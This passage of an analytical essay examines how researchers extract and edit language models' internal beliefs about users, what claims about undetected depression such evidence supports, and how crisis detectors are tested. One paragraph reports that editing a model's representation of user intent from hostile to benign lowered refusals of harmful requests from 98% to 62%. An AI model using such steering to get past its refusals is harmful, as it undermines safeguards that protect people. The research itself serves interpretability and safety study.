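Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, approached the problem from the other side, by starting from what a model answers when someone asks it about the user. They call these answers its beliefs. They worked with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and about 58,000 conversations and adversarial prompts:

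1. They gave the model a conversation and asked multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of the user, including gender, income, intentions and perceived emotional state. The options for emotional state were neutral, stressed, frustrated, angry, sad and excited.
2. They took the activations at the end of the conversation, h, and compressed them into 128 numbers: v = A h.
3. They gave a second copy of the model only the question, without the conversation, and added the compressed information to its activations: h′ = h + B v.
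4. They trained A and B, leaving the model itself unchanged, until the second copy's answers resembled those of the copy that had seen the conversation.

The 128 numbers therefore have to contain whatever the model needs to answer questions about the user. Editing them also changes the answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, pushing the numbers towards a different answer changed the model's answer 78% of the time. Pushing the raw activations in the same way worked 21% of the time, and a random push of the same size worked 13% of the time. In the other two models, editing the 128 numbers worked 51% and 44% of the time.

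This is good evidence that the extracted numbers influence what the model says about its user, but weaker evidence that an edit changes one belief at a time. When Holmov and colleagues edited one attribute in Llama, the answers about the other 12 also changed 37% of the time on average, so such an edit doesn't meet Harding's standard of leaving everything else as it was. An operator who edited the model to represent a user as sad might also have made it represent them as poorer or more hostile.

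Holmov and colleagues added explicit statements about the user, like "I don't have much money", to otherwise unrelated requests and trained probes on the resulting activations. The probes scored 0.98 to 0.99 on new examples of the same kind, where 1 is perfect. They scored only 0.39 to 0.43 on beliefs that the models formed from natural conversations, where chance was about 0.34. A probe trained on messages that say "I'm depressed" may therefore fail to detect depression in people who never mention it.

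The method includes no measurements of the users themselves. A probe counts as accurate if it matches the model's own answer, and Holmov and colleagues stress that this answer may be false or stereotyped. OLMo-3-7B's answer for the user's emotional state was "neutral" in 82% of conversations, but nobody knows how many of those users felt neutral. The method could still help separate the two claims about depression. The operator could add "is depressed now" and "will become depressed within six months" as attributes and check whether each can be edited without changing the other.

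### Varying the time and the person

The operator can test for time and person without editing the model at all. Suppose that an ordinary message gets a score of 0.20, and that three probes respond respectively to gloomy words, to the user's present depression and to the user's later risk:

| What the user writes | Gloomy words | Present depression | Later risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Nothing has been fun for weeks" | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
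| "Last spring nothing was fun for weeks, but I'm fine now" | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| "Nothing has been fun for my brother for weeks" | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| "I'm fine, but I get depressed whenever a contract ends, and this one ends in June" | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.65 |

A probe for later risk should respond at least somewhat to past episodes and to the brother's depression, because both raise the risk. The useful comparison is therefore in the last three rows, where only the probe for present depression should fall to its ordinary level.

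The operator should end each message with the same neutral sentence about the user, such as "I have a meeting tomorrow," and compare scores at that sentence, because Sofroniew and colleagues' results suggest that an emotion reading follows whoever the text is currently about. They also found that later layers handled negation better. In early layers, "feeling" and "not feeling" an emotion gave similar readings at the emotion word, so a probe on an early layer could fail this test even if later layers represent the message correctly.

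The operator can check whether a probe's score reflects the model's planned reply by adding an instruction after the message, asking for a warm response in one version and just the date in another. These models process text from left to right, so the instruction can't alter the activations on the message itself. If a probe applied just before the reply gives very different scores in the two versions, its score partly reflects the planned reply.

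These messages all state symptoms openly, and Holmov and colleagues' results give reason not to rely on such statements. The operator should therefore make the same changes to real conversations from people who denied being depressed, for instance by editing a mention of four weeks of early waking so that it happened the previous year or to a colleague.

### Editing the activations

A further test is to raise the probe's reading inside the model and see what else changes. The operator can ask how likely it is that the user is depressed now, and how likely it is that they will be depressed at some point in the next six months. The model's answers might be:

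| Edit | Depressed now | Depressed within six months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 20% |
| Raises a representation of present depression | 60% | 65% |
| Raises a representation of later risk | 10% | 50% |
| Makes the reply sound sadder | 10% | 20% |

Strengthening the model's representation of present depression should change both its answer about the user's current state and its forecast, because someone who is depressed today is likely to be depressed at some point in the next six months. Strengthening its representation of later risk should change only the forecast. The model's replies should also differ. It might ask how the user is coping today if it treats them as depressed now, but suggest ways of staying well if it treats them as at risk.

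The operator needs to compare each edit with random edits of the same size, because random edits changed 27% of the answers in one of Holmov and colleagues' models. The operator can also ask the model about someone else in the conversation. If the edit also makes the model describe the user's brother as depressed, it has probably made the model's answers more negative about everyone.

The test must also separate the user from the voice in the text. A cheerful novelist can write as a depressed narrator, and cheerful participants in Onysk and Huys's diary experiment could write despairing pages. Treating the narrator as depressed helps the model predict the next sentence, so if the operator changes the activations to correctly represent the writer as not depressed, the predictions should get worse. By Harding's test, the original activations were then not misrepresenting the writer, because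 they were never about the writer's mood. But if someone like the woman was depressed without noticing, and the activations represented her as not depressed, correcting them should improve the model's predictions of what she writes over the following days.

### Why an effect on replies does not make the attribution true

Sofroniew and colleagues give an example of how much an edit can change what a model says about a user. A user writes that their paintings predict the future and that they are now scared to paint disasters. Without any edit, the model politely suggested coincidence and selective memory. When the researchers strengthened the "loving" direction, it encouraged the belief. When they weakened the "calm" direction, it told the user that they were having a mental breakdown and needed a psychiatrist immediately. The user's message was the same each time, so the edit caused the diagnosis.

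Holmov and colleagues' experiment on harmful requests has the same structure. They changed Llama's representation of the user's intentions from hostile to benign, while the user's actual intentions stayed the same. Refusals fell from 98% to 62%, compared with 87% when they edited the representation of gender or made random changes. This shows that the model uses its representation of the user's intentions when it responds.

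The argument from optimal prediction gives some reason to expect that the beliefs a model relies on are usually correct. But those beliefs, like a detector's outputs, can be accurate on average and still be inaccurate for people who have not noticed their depression.

Only the interviews can show how often the model's belief is right. Suppose 1,000 users deny being depressed and interviewers find that 50 of them are. The model's reading for depression is high for 30 of the 50 and for 95 of the other 950. Lowering the reading makes the replies express less concern in all 125 cases, so the model uses it. But in 95 of those cases, or 76%, the user is not depressed.

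## Deciding what may be said and done on the evidence

In the last example, 125 users denied being depressed but had a high reading, and only 30 of them were depressed. Telling all 125 "You are depressed and have not noticed" would be false for the other 95, so the operator still has to decide what to tell them.

### What each kind of evidence permits

For each kind of evidence, the table gives a sentence that the operator could truthfully use and one that goes too far.

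| Evidence | The operator may say | The operator may not say |
|---|---|---|
| The score forecasts diagnoses | "People with scores like yours are more likely than others to receive a diagnosis of depression within six months." | "You are showing signs of depression." |
| It still does so among people with the same known risk factors | "Even among people with sleep and a history like yours, those with high scores are more likely to receive a diagnosis." | "Nothing else explains your score, so you must be depressed." |
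| It agrees with interviews held when people wrote | "People with scores like yours are more likely than others to be depressed now." | "You are depressed and have not noticed." |
| It also agrees with interviews among people who sincerely deny being depressed | "Of every 100 people who deny being depressed and have a high score, about 24 are depressed." | "You are one of the 24." |
| It also passes the tests on the model's internals | "The model represents some users as depressed, including some who have not noticed, and uses this when it replies." | "The model knows that you are depressed." |

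A detector does not have to satisfy the rows in order from the top. For example, if it agrees well with the March interviews but forecasts August diagnoses poorly, its operator can use the sentence about being depressed now but not the one about the next six months.

If the model passes the tests on its internals, that supports a claim about the model, but it doesn't let the operator tell the woman anything more about herself. If she asks how likely she is to be depressed, the answer is still 24 in 100, and that figure applies only if she resembles the people in the study.

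Before anyone tells a person that she is depressed and has not noticed, someone has to interview her about her symptoms and what she has noticed. A flag can be a good reason to offer that interview.

### What the wording changes for the person

Suppose the assistant had told the woman in March either "You are at raised risk of depression" or "You are depressed and have not noticed." After the first, she might try to prevent depression by working on her sleep, and check how she feels in a month. The second would call for an assessment soon, and perhaps treatment. If she is already depressed, the milder statement could be the less safe one, because she might spend that month on her sleep when she needs treatment.

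She can also dispute the two sentences in different ways. She can answer the claim about risk by arguing that the operator has compared her with the wrong people, because she wakes at four before every deadline and has never become depressed. Saying that she feels fine would not answer that claim, because nobody has said that she feels bad now. If she is told that she is depressed and has not noticed, the obvious reply is that she feels fine, but this doesn't rebut the claim, because someone who was depressed without noticing would sincerely say the same.

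The operator therefore owes her something specific she can check, because a score of 0.81 doesn't identify any observation she could explain or dispute. If an interviewer points out that she stopped seeing her friends in February, for example, she might answer that they have moved away.

Her staying well would not refute the claim about risk, but an interview in March could have refuted the claim about depression. Mistakes in the two claims also cause different harm. A mistaken warning about risk may leave her anxious for months about an illness that never comes. A mistaken claim about depression may also lead her doctor to overlook the real cause of her tiredness and make her doubt her own sense of how she feels.

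### The dispute over attenuated psychosis syndrome

Psychiatrists have argued over whether to treat a risk as a present disorder. *Values and DSM-5* (Gonçalves, Dantas and Banzato, 2016) describes one such dispute, which arose while the American Psychiatric Association was preparing the 2013 edition of its diagnostic manual. A working group proposed a diagnosis for people with at-risk mental states, first under the name "psychosis risk syndrome". Critics called it premature and confusing, partly because studies showed that these people already needed treatment for their symptoms. The group renamed it "attenuated psychosis syndrome" and presented it as a disorder in its own right, with psychotic symptoms too mild or too infrequent to count as psychosis.

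The new name changed the claim from a forecast to a description of the present. That description had some support, because many of the patients were anxious, withdrawn or struggling at school. Supporters argued that a diagnosis would get these patients treatment that insurers would pay for, even if they never became psychotic. Supporters also hoped to prevent some cases of psychosis and attract money for research. The National Alliance on Mental Illness, a large American advocacy organisation, supported including the diagnosis but wanted a very high threshold for prescribing antipsychotic drugs.

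The best-known opponent was Allen Frances, who had chaired the task force for the previous edition. He argued that most young people given the diagnosis would never become psychotic, but many would receive antipsychotics, which can cause serious side effects and had not been shown to prevent psychosis. He also expected the label to cause needless worry, lower people's ambitions and expose them to discrimination. Researchers in the field agreed that antipsychotics worked no better than gentler treatments. Frances replied that drug companies would exploit any new diagnosis, whatever the working group intended.

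The association put the syndrome in Section III of the manual, among conditions for further study. Officially, this was because the field trials had recruited too few patients to measure how reliably clinicians could make the diagnosis. That left open the main question of whether a diagnosis is the right way to describe a risk, which it may not be even if clinicians can make it reliably. The syndrome was still in Section III in the manual's later text revision, according to Vasiliu, Marinescu and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinical Perspective on Multidimensional Assessment of Clinical High-Risk States for Psychosis*.

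Current figures support Frances's view that few people who meet the high-risk criteria become psychotic, but they also show that the criteria help predict who will. Raballo, Preti and Poletti (2026), in *Discriminative validity of Clinical High-Risk Status for Psychosis among help-seekers*, pooled 14 studies of people who had sought help and estimated that 14.7% of those who met the criteria became psychotic, compared with 1.6% of those who did not. The 14.7% is probably somewhat low, because they counted the 22% of high-risk participants who dropped out as not having become psychotic.

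Transition rates also depend on the length of follow-up. *Clinical prediction model for transition to psychosis* cites a meta-analysis with rates of 14% after one year, 25% after three and 35% after ten. Most of these people had not become psychotic even after ten years, so the evidence would not have supported describing them as "already in the early stages of psychosis". Describing them as "well" would often have been wrong too, because 30–40% of those who do not become psychotic still have high-risk symptoms two or three years later, according to *The electroencephalography protocol for the Accelerating Medicines Partnership® Schizophrenia Program*.

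Raballo and colleagues conclude that the next edition should consider the syndrome a risk category that guides how much care to offer, rather than a categorical disorder. This seems the better reading of their results, because a tenfold difference in later psychosis is a good reason to monitor someone but not evidence that they have a psychotic disorder now.

The harm done by the label is harder to measure, because people may be ashamed of their symptoms whether or not anyone labels them. Yang, Link and colleagues (2018), in *Drivers of Stigma for the Clinical High-Risk State for Psychosis*, set out to separate the stigma of the label from the stigma of the symptoms in 170 people at high risk of psychosis. *Parsing stigma's relationship with the psychosocial functioning of youth* describes a way to do this with two matching sets of questions about shame, secrecy and discrimination, one about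 being told of the risk and the other about the symptoms. If researchers only compared labelled patients with healthy people, they would attribute both kinds of stigma to the label.

Different wording may make describing someone as at risk of psychosis less stigmatizing. In *Can the Stigmatizing Risks of the ‘At-Risk’ State Be Reduced*, Koren, Radin-Gilboa and colleagues (2018) note that doctors speak of a "high-risk pregnancy", not "miscarriage risk syndrome". They suggest describing psychosis risk similarly, as a risk to an ordinary function such as telling what is real. They report preliminary support from experiments in which members of the public and professionals read about an invented adolescent. These reactions are only indirect evidence of how a real adolescent would take the news. An operator who sends alerts could get more direct evidence by asking flagged users corresponding questions.

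### Acting on a forecast alone

Prevention may not require any claim about a person's present state. In the earlier example, the detector flagged 200 users, and 60 of them received a diagnosis by August. If the operator offered all 200 a short course on sleeping better, and the course prevented a fifth of those diagnoses, 12 fewer people would be diagnosed, or one for about every 17 offered the course. The operator would not need to know who was already depressed in March, and the course may also help people who merely sleep badly. Proving that the detector finds depression people have not noticed could take thousands of interviews, and some users would fall ill while the operator waited.

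For people at high risk of psychosis, Raballo and colleagues similarly recommend closer monitoring, information, family involvement and psychological help, without a premature diagnosis or unnecessarily intensive treatment.

The main objection is that a forecast does not show what would help. If the detector mostly responds to a parent's death in childhood, a sleep course may prevent nothing. Users who are already depressed may need treatment, and the course could delay it. Another objection is that someone who asks for help with a late project has not agreed to a forecast of their mental health.

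Acting on the forecast also makes the detector harder to evaluate. If the course works, fewer flagged users fall ill and the detector looks worse. Alerts can also make the detector look better by prompting people to see a doctor, since more of them then receive a diagnosis even if no more of them are depressed. The operator can deal with both problems by randomly choosing which consenting flagged users get the offer first and interviewing everyone in August.

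On balance, a forecast justifies an offer that people can refuse and that does little harm to those who are well, especially if the offer includes a proper assessment. A forecast does not justify medication with serious side effects, or telling a family that their relative is ill. If all 200 flagged users took such a drug, at least 140 of them would bear its side effects even though they would not have gone on to receive a diagnosis.

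### How often a flag is right when few people are in crisis

Those calculations assumed that 30% of flagged users would later receive a diagnosis. Crises are much rarer. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

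Suppose 0.15% of one million users are in crisis, and a detector has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%:

| | In crisis | Not in crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,200 | 49,925 | 51,125 |
| Not flagged | 300 | 948,575 | 948,875 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,200 of the 51,125 flags are right, or about 2.3%. For half of the flags to be right at the same sensitivity, the specificity would have to be about 99.88%. If 5% of users were in the state, about 46% of the same detector's flags would be right, and if 20% were, 80% would be.

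Whether 2.3% is acceptable depends on what happens after someone is flagged. Showing a helpline number to 49,925 people who do not need it does them very little harm. Telling them they are suicidal, or sending the police, would be indefensible.

OpenAI calls the 0.15% an initial estimate that may change materially, and explains that finding a useful share of rare cases means accepting some false alarms. Even a low rate of false alarms can greatly inflate the estimate. If the true figure were 0.10%, wrongly counting one user in 2,000 would raise the estimate to 0.15%.

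The 0.15% figure is also based on what people express rather than what they feel. Someone who writes openly about a plan to die has usually noticed the thought, while someone in an unnoticed crisis may write nothing explicit. The rate of unnoticed crises could be higher or lower than 0.15%, so the 2.3% illustrates how rarity affects a detector but does not estimate how well one would find unaware people.

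In September 2026, NPR (2026) reported that more than a million users a week discuss suicide or self-harm, a figure still based on OpenAI's 2025 data. The user base is now over 900 million a week, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. At that scale, the detector in the example would raise about 46 million flags a week, far too many for people to review.

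### What deployed crisis detectors are tested against

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets adults name someone for the company to notify. If software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person, and a small team of people reviews the case. If OpenAI sends a notice, it tells the contact only that self-harm "came up in a potentially concerning way" and does not share the conversation. OpenAI acknowledges that a notice may not reflect exactly what the user is experiencing. The notice's wording is sensible because reviewers can check what came up in a conversation but not what the user feels. But the feature protects only users who have set it up, and NPR found that new users were not told about it.

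Anthropic is similarly cautious about what a flag means. Its *Protecting the well-being of our users* describes a classifier that shows a banner with sources of help when a conversation involves possible suicidal thoughts or fiction about suicide, so a novelist who is not in distress can correctly trigger it. The post's accuracy figures measure Claude's replies, not how often the classifier is right. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, responded appropriately in 86% of longer test conversations. OpenAI's 2025 evaluations also assessed replies, and the clinicians who judged them agreed with each other 71–77% of the time.

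The most informative test of detection used real conversations with Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, most of whom work for the company behind Ash, had clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing any detector's output. The clinicians found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. The researchers' auditing language model had flagged all six and five others, so 55% of its flags were right. Because there were only six cases, its true sensitivity (the share of such conversations it catches) could be as low as 54%. If such content appeared in 0.15% of conversations instead of 1%, only about 15% of its flags would be right at the same accuracy.

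The classifier that runs alongside Ash missed more. Across 20,000 conversations, the auditing model flagged 800, of which the classifier had flagged 456. Clinicians checked the rest and confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 80. Even if all 456 were real cases, the classifier would have found only 85% of the real cases among the 800. Ash itself had offered crisis resources in 77 of the 80 conversations, which made up for most of the classifier's misses. One user, who was aware of their suicidal thoughts, expressed them in an invented code of shapes and colours that Ash recognised and the classifier did not.

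Other tests use invented users. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians rated 90 conversations with simulated users, each of whom had an assigned level of suicide risk. For *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), clinicians wrote the users' side of 718 conversations and set criteria for a good reply. Even when models met every criterion for recognising the crisis, they missed at least one recommended step towards help 35.3% of the time. Rein and colleagues do not claim that their scores correlate with real-world harm.

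Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports that Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, used more than a dozen test accounts to check ChatGPT's alerts to parents. Alerts about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders often came late or not at all. OpenAI objects that much of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active.

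All these tests take their labels from a script or from what a reader can find in the conversation. Neither kind of label can show whether a detector works for someone who has not noticed their own state. If the woman was depressed in March, a clinician who read only her messages about a late project and a bad night might well have labeled them no cause for concern, and the test would then have scored a correct flag as an error.
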